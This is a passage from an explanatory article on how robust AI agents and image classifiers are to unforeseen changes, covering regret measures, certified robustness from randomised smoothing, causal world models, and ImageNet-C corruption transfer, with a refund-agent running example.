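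The difference comes from the physics. When the pole leans right, the agent should push right whether gravity is weak or strong, and making the push somewhat stronger doesn't change its direction. A steady force on the cart acts even when the pole is upright. If that force drives the cart to the right, the agent should probably push left in situations where it would otherwise have pushed right.

The extreme cases also show why low performance differs from high regret. When the sideways force exceeds the push strength of 10, neither push can cancel it and the pole is bound to fall. The agent scores badly, but the best possible agent would too, so there is little or no regret.

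Some CartPole agents cope less well with changes in gravity. In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) trained deep Q-learning agents under one value of gravity and tested them under another. These agents use a neural network to learn the value of each push by trial and error. They needed networks with more layers to reach a given score, especially when gravity increased. The look-ahead agent's tolerance thus depended on its design as well as on the task.

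### When the right action changes

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each observation. After a moderate change in gravity, the old policy is still nearly the best, so the agent can keep it. If a sideways force appears, however, the best push for the same four observed numbers may be different, and keeping the old policy lowers performance.

Boult and colleagues suggest telling these cases apart by taking an agent that is optimal in the normal world and measuring its regret in the altered one. If the regret is zero, a near-optimal agent can ignore the novelty, but if it is positive, the agent could gain by updating its model. In *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023) built a CartPole agent that updates its model. It compares what happens with what the model predicts, infers a novelty from the discrepancy, and searches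 for a revised model.

The old policy can also fail when the right output stays the same. The refund in the order record is still £40 after the refund field is renamed, but a policy that looks only for `refunded_amount` will miss it.

An evaluator can test tolerance by comparing the agent's output before and after a perturbation, and counting any difference as a failure, only if the right action stays the same. This works for the order record, provided the original refund was correct. When a field in the payment tool is renamed, the test fails an agent that switches to the new name and passes one that keeps writing the old one. It would also pass a CartPole agent that made its usual pushes while a sideways force brought the pole down. When a perturbation changes the right action, the evaluator has to work out that action again or check the result directly, for instance by looking at whether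 £40 reached the customer.

Jensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a system to be robust. An invariant vehicle drives the same way in all road conditions, which may help it deliver on time. A responsive vehicle slows down when snow or dust obscures the road, and an adaptive one learns from experience how dust affects its braking. The researchers generally prefer invariance where it works, because it takes no time to adapt, but expect responsive and adaptive systems to cope with a wider range of changes. An evaluator who demanded a constant speed would penalise the responsive vehicle for slowing down in snow. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* notes that if no change in a set ever altered the right decision, the best policy would be constant.

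### Problems with using regret

Regret is a score for actions already taken. Boult and colleagues accept that nobody can know the risk of an unknown state until it becomes known. The refund agent cannot stop itself when its regret passes £20, because it would have to know the right refund to calculate its regret. Outside a test, the shop has to wait for an audit or a complaint to find out.

The result also depends on the period the loss covers. If the loss covers only the next 0.02 seconds, the push that makes the pole's fall unavoidable may add no loss at that step. When the pole later passes 12 degrees, neither push could have prevented it, so the regret is zero at that step too. An agent could therefore drop the pole without recording any regret. Similarly, if the shop's loss covers a single conversation, it excludes the later harm from a false note that the agent leaves in a customer's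 file.

Choosing the best action for comparison is also difficult. Anyone can program a near-optimal agent for CartPole, but most tasks have no such agent. If the shop uses its own staff as the reference and they also overlook `credit_issued`, the agent's regret is zero even though customers collect double refunds. Boult and colleagues (2022) recommend a near-optimal baseline for this reason.

That study used a three-dimensional version of CartPole in which balls fly around the cart. It set the limit on regret by the amount of variation in the normal world, and called an agent robust to an altered world $x$ if

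$$|\mathcal{R}_a(x)-\mu|<2\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a baseline agent's regret in the normal world. One team devised the changes and ran the tests, while another built the agent without knowing what the changes would be. The table gives the results for an agent that looked one or two steps ahead. A score of 1 means that the pole stayed up throughout.

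| What changed | Detection rate | Trials counted as robust | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The balls themselves, such as their number or size | 100% | 93% | 0.74 |
| The balls' actions, such as aiming at the cart | 100% | 46% | 0.47 |
| Relations between things | 3% | 99% | 0.87 |
| Interactions, such as balls acting together | 1% | 98% | 0.90 |

The agent tolerated the last two kinds of change and rarely detected them. It detected every change in the balls' actions but could not cope with most of them. But the limit was generous. In the hardest tests with altered balls, 88% of trials still counted as robust even though the average score fell to 0.64, compared with about 0.9 when interactions changed. A limit based on normal variation allows an erratic agent a larger drop in performance than a steady one. The formula also uses the absolute difference, so an agent that did much better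 than usual would not count as robust.

The study also simplified regret to the share of time the pole was not balanced, without subtracting what the best agent would have lost. Some balls flew at the cart faster than it could move, so part of the measured loss was unavoidable. The 46% in the table therefore probably understates how close the agent came to the best possible performance.

An average can hide a large loss. If the agent handles 999 altered records correctly and overpays one customer by £5,000, its average regret is only £5. The definition above avoids this by applying the limit to every case, but a shop cannot test every record, and a test based on the average would bring the problem back. Reporting the share of cases within the limit also hides the size of the loss, because the share is 99.9% whether the agent overpaid the remaining customer by £50 or £5,000. *Provable Guarantees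 on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (2021) instead considers a decision rule's worst performance over a set of interventions that the modeller finds plausible. This protects against a bad case hidden by an average, as long as the modeller included that case in the set. For refunds, a cap on the largest single loss seems worth having alongside any average.

### Predicting how hard a novelty will be

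Regret can be measured only after an agent has met a novelty, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the novelty's difficulty beforehand. In *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier theory needs an optimal agent, which may be hard to obtain. They instead use agents that act at random, and compare the solutions these agents find by chance before and after a change.

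Their test environment was Science Birds, a clone of the game Angry Birds. Fifty random agents explored the levels for 100 episodes, and the researchers kept the sequences of actions that won. For winning sequences of $n$ actions, the distance between the old world $A$ and the new world $B$ is

$$D_n=\frac{(|A_n|-|B_n|)+\sum d}{\max(|A|,|B|)}$$

where $|A_n|$ and $|B_n|$ are the numbers of winning sequences of that length, and $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the totals. The sum adds up how far winning sequences in one world lie from their nearest counterparts in the other. The researchers then combine the values for all lengths into one score. The score rises when solutions disappear or move, and it can be negative if the change creates new ones.

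Nikonova and colleagues classified 12 novelties as easy, medium or hard by this score, then tested agents designed to deal with novelty on more than 1,000 levels for each. The agents passed 39% of levels with easy novelties, 39% with medium ones and 22% with hard ones, so the score identified the hard group but did little to separate easy from medium. Predictions for individual novelties were less reliable. One "easy" novelty reduced the pass rate by 13 percentage points, while a "medium" one reduced it by only 2. Two of the three "hard" novelties reduced it less than two of the "medium" ones did. The researchers suspect that random variation and too few sampled levels caused some of the errors.

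Difficulty also depends on whether the agent has to detect the novelty or tolerate it. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) calculated in advance how hard changes in Angry Birds would be to detect, and compared the results with human players. Every player noticed one type of change in the levels rated easy, and nobody noticed it in those rated hard. But a novelty that is easy to detect can be hard to tolerate. In the three-dimensional CartPole study, the agent took about 15 episodes to detect the mildest changes in the balls' actions and only four to detect the most severe. The share of trials counted as robust was 80% for the mildest changes and 17% for the most severe.

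A broader approach is to measure the complexity of the whole setting. Doctor and colleagues separate complexity, which describes the space of possibilities, from difficulty, which is the challenge of a specific novelty within it. They divide complexity into an intrinsic part, which is the same for every agent, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's skills. They estimate both parts by measuring how large the space is, how rare successful strategies are, and how varied the relevant information is. For a game, one measure of size is $\log_{10}(b^d)$, where $b$ is the typical number of moves available at each turn and $d$ is the number of turns in an average game.

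Their examples show why complexity is only a rough guide to lost performance. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex, but may make the task easier by blocking wrong turns. Increasing the number of paths from two to ten makes the maze harder if only one path leads out, but not if they all do. An earlier paper, *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023), describes a setting where only one path leads to each final state, so a single wrong decision cannot be corrected and a small perturbation could greatly reduce performance.

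Both papers also describe an underwater vehicle whose developers moved it from a simulator to the sea. In the simulator, perception changed only when the vehicle's situation changed, but in the sea, many different sensor readings can correspond to the same situation. A system built for the simulator therefore keeps reporting discrepancies at sea and may get stuck making new plans. The developers solved this by grouping readings into ranges before passing them to the planner, so that small differences no longer registered as discrepancies.

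To apply Nikonova and colleagues' method to the refund agent, the shop would need a copy of its system with the altered field already in place, because the random agents have to act in both the original system and the altered one. The method could help the shop decide which planned changes to test most thoroughly, but it cannot estimate the difficulty of a change that nobody has thought to simulate.

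## What can and cannot be guaranteed against unnamed perturbations

No agent can tolerate every perturbation, because some perturbations remove the information that the right action depends on. Suppose half of the customers who return a £60 coat have already had £20 back, and the other half have had nothing. A fault then blanks the refund field in every record, so the two groups look identical. The right payment is £40 for one group and £60 for the other. If the agent pays £40 with probability $q$ and £60 otherwise, its chance of being right is

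$$\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12 .$$

The value of $q$ cancels out, so no rule for reading the record does better than a coin toss, no matter how much training went into the rule.

Regret allows for this case, since nobody could do better from the same record. But different perturbations can give one record two meanings. Suppose one software update makes the field show the amount already refunded, while another makes it show the amount still owed. If the record for the £60 coat shows 20, the agent should pay £40 after the first update and £20 after the second. An agent that can't tell which update happened can't pay the right amount in both cases, so it can't match someone who knows. A tolerance requirement therefore has to limit the perturbations it covers.

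The argument applies only to the information the agent has when it acts. If the agent can check the payment ledger or ask the customer, it may be able to tell the cases apart.

*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) derives a related limit for vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. The proof uses the data processing inequality, the information-theory result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The bound covers small pixel changes and many other transformations of the input, provided they affect the robot's action only through what it observes. It excludes distribution shifts, because the proof assumes that the right action stays fixed.

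### Certificates from added noise

Guarantees are possible for a stated set of perturbations. Randomised smoothing provides one for image classifiers. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs them all through an ordinary classifier $f$ and returns the most common answer. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}(f(x+\eta)=c),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

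where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

$p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most common class and the runner-up among the noisy copies. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28. With noise of 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is $0.25\times2.56$, or about 0.64.

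The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 allows one value to change by 163 levels out of 255, or 1,000 values to change by about 5 levels each.

The proof covers the worst classifier that fits the measured class probabilities. A change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud overlaps with the old one, so even with this classifier, a change of size $d$ leaves the top class with a probability of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$. In the example, this lower bound is 75% for a change of 0.3 and falls to 50% at 0.64, where another class could become the top class. The proof doesn't depend on how the original classifier works, so it applies to neural networks of any size.

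Nobody can compute the class probabilities of a large network exactly, so the method estimates them. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph and left at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images.

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. The table gives the best results on ImageNet for each radius.

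| Radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified at that radius | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the certificate cannot extend beyond $R$ without more knowledge of the classifier, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same class probabilities would give a different answer. The certified set is therefore exactly a ball around the image, and harmless changes can easily fall outside it. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. Brightening each by one level out of 255 is almost invisible, but the size of the change is 1.5, more than twice the radius in the earlier example, so the certificate does not cover the brighter image even though the classifier may well get it right.

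A renamed database field has no natural size on this scale. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that guarantees for language models also need a stated limit on the change. Its bound excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions. The paper offers an empirical model for these attacks instead of a proof.

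*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) deals with accidental changes, whose true distribution $D$ is unknown. It starts with a certificate for a simple reference distribution, such as uniform noise within a box $B$, and converts it using

$$P_D(A)\le C\,V_B\,P_u(A)+\epsilon_B .$$

Here $A$ is a failure, $P_u(A)$ is its probability under the reference distribution and $V_B$ is the volume of the box. The constant $C$ limits how concentrated the real perturbations are within the box, and $\epsilon_B$ allows for those outside it. Suppose the failure probability is 0.1% under the reference distribution, $CV_B$ is 20 and 1% of real perturbations fall outside the box. The real failure rate is then at most 3%. But this bound requires someone to supply $C$ and $\epsilon_B$, and if nobody has described the perturbation, $\epsilon_B$ could be close to 1.

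### Certificates for policies

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended smoothing to agents that act over many steps. Their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before it chooses an action. The certificate covers the total reward, so individual actions may change. In the video game Pong, for example, a wrong move matters much less when the ball is moving away from the paddle than when it is close.

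The attacker has a single budget $B$ for the whole episode. If $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, the attacker must keep

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\delta_t\|^2}\le B .$$

It can watch what the agent does and save its budget for the most damaging moment. This makes the proof harder than for single images, because later perturbations can depend on noise that the agent added earlier. Kumar and colleagues showed that the worst case is no worse than if the attacker had spent the whole budget on the first observation. If the agent reaches a goal with probability $p$ when nobody interferes, its probability of success under attack is at least

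$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

If the budget and noise level are both 0.5, an agent that normally succeeds 95% of the time is guaranteed to succeed at least 74% of the time.

In the cart-and-pole task and one-round games of Pong, the guaranteed average reward exceeded what undefended agents earned under attack. But the certificates did not scale to full-length Pong games.

A single budget across all steps suits an attacker who chooses when to act better than it suits a lasting fault, such as a scratched lens that alters every frame. A budget of 0.5 allows a perturbation of size 0.05 at each of 100 steps, but only 0.005 at each of 10,000. The certificate also covers only changes to observations, so it does not apply to even a tiny sideways force on the cart, which changes how the cart moves.

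*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives tighter bounds as the budget grows and covers attacks on the agent's actions. Its experiments confirm that too much noise lowers the reward. According to *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), the certified reward for smoothed policies still drops quickly to zero as the permitted perturbation grows, and is well below what the same agent earns without noise.

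### Attacks that training did not include

Other researchers study how much protection carries over from attacks used in training to unforeseen attacks. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines a threat model as a rule that lists the altered versions of each input available to an attacker. The classifier trains against a source threat model $S$ but faces a target threat model $T$, which contains everything in $S$ and more. $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the classifier's average losses when the attacker picks the worst version of each input allowed by $S$ and $T$, respectively.

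Their classifier consists of a feature extractor $h$, which turns an input into a list of numbers, followed by a final classifier. They bound the extra loss from the unforeseen attack by

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma_{\mathcal{G}}\,\mathcal{V}(h,T).$$

The variation $\mathcal{V}(h,T)$ is the largest distance between the features of any two versions of an input in $T$, averaged over inputs. The bound assumes that the constants $\rho$ and $\sigma_{\mathcal{G}}$ limit how fast the loss and the final classifier's output, respectively, can change.

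Nobody can measure variation over an unknown target $T$, so the guarantee relies on another assumption, that an expansion function $s$ gives an upper limit on the variation over $T$ based on the variation over $S$. If $s$ triples its input, both constants are 1, and the variation over $S$ is 0.1, then the unforeseen attack adds at most 0.3 to the loss. Developers can lower this limit by training for less variation over $S$, even if they do not know $T$.

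The researchers proved that such a function exists for certain linear feature extractors when both threat models limit the size of a change by standard measures of distance. In general, none exists if training includes no perturbations, because the source variation is then zero whatever the extractor does with altered inputs. For neural networks, the question remains open. The researchers tested 315 saved versions of an image network for each of two training attacks, and a linear function bounded the target variation. But those tests covered only different limits on pixel changes. No comparable result relates variation under misspelt field names to variation under renamed ones.

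For one network that classified small photographs, training for low variation raised accuracy against the worst of several attacks from 1% to 15% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 86% to 73%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be quite loose and may poorly predict the loss from an unforeseen attack.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) removes the assumption that the new attack includes everything in the old one. It bounds the difference in loss between any two attacks by how far each can move the network's raw output scores, plus an allowance for sampling error. Developers still cannot compute this bound in advance, because it depends on how far the new attack can move those scores.

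The same researchers study a goal that allows time for repairs. When the defender discovers a new attack, it must keep the loss below one limit during a grace period and below a stricter limit afterwards. The loss counts only attacks that the defender has discovered. In the shop, the grace period would start when the accounts department noticed the double refunds, perhaps months after the database team renamed the field.

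*Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to attacks, notes that researchers have little theoretical understanding of which other attacks a defence will resist when they know one that it resists. Learning theory offers firmer guarantees, but for a class of changes that someone has specified. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, consider a set $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations that leave the correct label unchanged. They look for a single predictor from a class $\mathcal{H}$ whose worst error over $\mathcal{T}$ is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. With probability $1-\delta$, a sufficient number of training examples is of the order of

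$$\frac{\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T})+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The VC dimension, written $\mathrm{vc}$, is the largest number of inputs that a class of predictors can label in every possible way. The class $\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T}$ contains every predictor formed by applying a transformation in $\mathcal{T}$ and then a predictor in $\mathcal{H}$. For common neural networks and linear transformations, which include rotating or shifting an image, $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T})$ is no larger than $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})$. But Montasser and colleagues also show that a learner that must pick its predictor from $\mathcal{H}$ can need arbitrarily many examples, even when $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})$ is 1.

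The blank-field problem still applies to this guarantee. If $\mathcal{T}$ includes a transformation that makes all inputs identical, and the two labels are equally common, no classifier can have a worst-case error below one half. When nobody knows which transformations matter, the proposed approach is to choose a broad set and aim for low error on as many of them as possible.

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) studies learners that interact with an attacker or have access to attacks on their predictors, without being given a description of the perturbations. It bounds how many interactions a learner needs. The shop has no comparable source of information about changes its database team has not yet made.

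### What low regret implies about the agent

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Such a model describes which variables directly influence which others and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict the effects of intervening on any of them.

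The theorem covers local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to zero or adding 5. The agent has a policy for each intervention or mixture, and researchers can reconstruct the causal model from how those policies differ.

*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a small numerical example that also works for the shop. Suppose an agent sends returned coats to resale or repair without seeing them, and scores one point for each correct choice. With the usual courier, a share $r$ of coats arrives undamaged, and researchers want to find $r$. They tell the agent that the usual courier will deliver the coat with probability $q$, and that otherwise it will certainly be damaged. Resale then earns $rq$ points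 on average, and repair earns $1-rq$.

An optimal agent chooses resale when $q$ is high and repair when it is low. If it switches at $q=5/7$, the two choices must be equally good there, so

$$r=\frac{1}{2q}=0.7 .$$

The researchers have learned how the courier affects the coats just by asking the agent what it would do.

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. If its regret is at most 0.02 points, the estimate of $r$ will be wrong by at most about 0.014, and doubling the regret roughly doubles the possible error. Richens and Everitt proved that the error grows linearly with regret in general, provided the regret is small compared with the optimal agent's score. Weak causal links may be missing from the recovered model. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies whose regret grows linearly with the model's error.

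The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must have low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on every environment variable, including variables it cannot observe. The variables must include all common causes, and the researchers must know how decisions are scored. The agent's decision must not influence the parts of the environment that affect its score. Image classification meets this condition, for example. The best policy must also differ between at least some possible environments. Even then, the theorem does not hold in rare environments, such as one where a variable affects only the spread of the scores and not their average.

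The agent in the theorem knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt chose this case because it is easier than dealing with an unknown change, so any knowledge the agent needs here is also necessary when the change is unknown. But the theorem does not cover a fixed policy facing a harmless change, such as the cart-and-pole agent under moderately different gravity. Ceriscioli and Mohan point out that an agent needs no causal model to be robust if one policy is optimal under every shift. The refund agent's tolerance of a new packaging-colour field is therefore not evidence that it understands how the shop works.

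Where the best policy does vary, the theorem limits what training can guarantee. Suppose torn boxes and damaged coats often occur together in the shop's records, and the shop then introduces stronger boxes. To predict how many coats will now arrive damaged, the agent needs to know whether torn boxes lead to damage or rough handling causes both. Past records alone generally cannot show which explanation is right. Richens and Everitt conclude that no training method can guarantee low regret across all such shifts unless its data or additional assumptions identify the causal relations.

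Most agents influence their environment. Richens and Everitt expected their theorem to extend to tasks where this happens, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. The paper also applies the result to multi-agent settings and to sequential tasks where the agent observes only part of the state.

According to their workshop paper, the source of the coat example's numbers, the recovery algorithm requires a list of all the variables and access to an optimal policy for every mixture of interventions. The researchers must also know the causal links immediately around the decision and how the decision affects the variables it directly influences. For the refund agent, they would already have to know what a payment call does, and renaming a field in the payment tool can change what the call does.

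*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) considers an agent that is not told which shift has occurred. The agent starts with a causal model and a set of possible shifts, assigns a probability to each combination of state and shift, and updates these probabilities after every observation. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value of the best plan over a fixed number of steps keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms rely on, so those algorithms still apply. The agent can therefore weigh the possible shifts as it plans, while it is still working out which one occurred. But a shift outside the set starts with a probability of zero, and no observation can raise it.

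## Whether training on some perturbations protects against others

Training the refund agent on misspelt field names might also help it cope with renamed ones, but developers have to test whether it does. Researchers have tested this kind of transfer most directly in image recognition, because a program can alter thousands of photographs in a controlled way without changing the right answers. Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and ResNet-50, a common network that labels about 76% of unaltered test images correctly.

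### Two ways to train on altered images

A network learns from batches of labelled images. For each batch, the training program computes the loss, which here measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Data augmentation adds a step before this, in which the program alters images at random and keeps their labels. With Gaussian noise, the aim is to find the weights $\theta$ that achieve

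$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big]$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label, $\eta$ is the noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength.

Adversarial training replaces the random alteration with the most damaging one that the program can find:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

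The search for $\delta$ takes several rounds. In each round, the program calculates how to change each pixel slightly to raise the loss, makes that change, and trims the total change to stay within the limit $\varepsilon$. After the last round, it adjusts the weights to improve the network's answer on the altered image. For the next batch, it searches again using the updated network.

The limit usually takes one of two forms. An $L_\infty$ limit caps the change to each pixel value, often at 4 or 8 levels out of 255. An $L_2$ limit caps the overall size of the change, measured as it is for the certificates from added noise.

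### How ImageNet-C measures error

ImageNet-C is Hendrycks and Dietterich's test of corrupted ImageNet photographs. Its 15 types of corruption fall into four groups.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog and brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression |

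Each type comes in five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of every photograph. Where possible, the corruption also varies from image to image, so each photograph has a different fog pattern, for example.

Some corruptions hide objects more than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the share of images that network $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

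$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} .$$

For example, if AlexNet gets 80% of foggy images wrong and another network gets 60% wrong, the second network's corruption error for fog is 75%. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruption types. ResNet-50's mean is 76.7%, and its errors on individual types range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass.

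A network can get a low corruption error just by being more accurate on all images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on unaltered images before dividing. On this measure, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNet family.

The choice of measure affects this verdict. AlexNet labels 56.5% of unaltered images correctly but only 21.1% of ImageNet-C images, as Rusak, Schott and colleagues report in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% to 39.2%. It therefore loses slightly more percentage points than AlexNet (37 against 35) but a smaller share of its original score (48% against 63%).

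### Conflicting results on transfer

Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an early study in which fine-tuning (further training) a network on images with one type of blur was not enough to protect it against other types.

Rusak and colleagues obtained better results with ordinary Gaussian noise. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with noise added to half the images in each batch. The results depended heavily on the strength of the noise, and the best $\sigma$ was about 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1. They point out that an earlier study that found no transfer had used far stronger noise, and that another that found weak transfer had added noise to every image and trained its network from scratch.

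They also developed adversarial noise training, in which a second network learns to generate the noise that causes the classifier to make the most errors. The two networks train in turns. The classifier also trains on noise from earlier versions of the second network so that it still tolerates that noise. Without this step, accuracy fell by about two points. The table gives the percentage of images that each version of ResNet-50 labelled correctly.

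| Training | Unaltered images | All 15 corruptions | The 12 corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| Adversarial noise and images repainted in random styles | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |

Training on Gaussian noise improved average accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions by almost five points, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The averages also imply that accuracy on the three noise corruptions rose much more, from about 27% to 59%.

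They also tested a version of adversarial noise training that treated each pixel separately. It almost doubled the amount of random noise needed to make the classifier fail, compared with Gaussian training, but raised accuracy on the other 12 corruptions by only 0.6 points.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained ResNet-50 networks on one or several corruptions, picking a corruption and a severity at random for each image, and tested them on the others. Robustness sometimes transferred, but overall the networks were robust only to the corruptions they had been trained on.

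The two studies differ partly in emphasis, since both found the largest gains on the trained corruption. The training method probably also contributed to the difference. When Rusak and colleagues trained on a mix of the five noise severities used in ImageNet-C, accuracy on the 12 other corruptions was 45.2%, compared with 47.1% when they used the single best noise strength. Taori and colleagues used random severities, which resemble the less effective mix.

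### Similarity between training and test

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suggest that protection carries over when the training perturbations resemble the new one. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on motion blur, which none had been trained on. Networks trained on geometric changes did much better than the baseline, while those trained on colour changes did not. The geometric training overlaid shifted copies of the same image, which looks much like blur.

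To measure this similarity, the researchers apply an alteration to a fixed sample of images and record how it changes the last hidden layer of a network trained without such alterations. The average change, $f(t)$, describes the alteration $t$ as a list of numbers. The distance from a training scheme to a corruption is then

$$d(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

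where $A$ is a large sample of alterations from the training scheme $p_a$, and $p_c$ is the distribution of the corruption. Only the closest training example counts.

Another experiment supports using the closest example instead of the average. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise, so a few relevant examples were enough.

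They then built 512 training schemes from every combination of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the distance and the error rate had a rank correlation above 0.6, where 1 means the two always rose together. Brightness was one of the exceptions, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary photographs.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. The researchers designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from the originals by their measure. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training made about as many errors on the new test (57.7%) as on the old one (58.1%). The table shows by how many percentage points each training method reduced each error rate.

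| Training method | What it does to images | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | Applies learned combinations of common edits | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | Adds noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Repaints them in other styles | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | Blends several altered copies | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise training | Adds the most confusing noise | 9.3 | 3.8 |
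| DeepAugment | Distorts them inside another network | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | Combines both methods | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost some of its advantage, and Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it. Five robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, which suggests the new corruptions were not harder in general.

The results for adversarial noise training are weaker than its average suggests. Most of its 3.8-point gain came from one new corruption, blue noise, where error fell from 69% to 36%. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise, so their measure may have misclassified it as dissimilar. On the other nine corruptions, the average error was 55.9%, against 56.5% for ordinary training. Error rose on several of them, including a checkerboard pattern. The comparison is not exact, because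 the researchers used a published network with somewhat different training settings, but there is little sign of transfer beyond noise.

Broader methods such as AugMix and DeepAugment did better. They combine many kinds of change, so at least one is more likely to resemble a new corruption. Adding alterations unlike the new corruption did little harm as long as the training also included a similar one. Robot developers use a comparable approach when they randomise their simulators.

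Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruptions like other data, with separate sets for training, tuning and testing. By that standard, ImageNet-C is tiny, with only 15 types of corruption across a million or more images. A fair test needs a held-out family, a group of similar perturbations that developers keep out of training, because excluding only the exact test corruption is not enough if training includes a near copy of it.

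### Attacks that the developers did not expect

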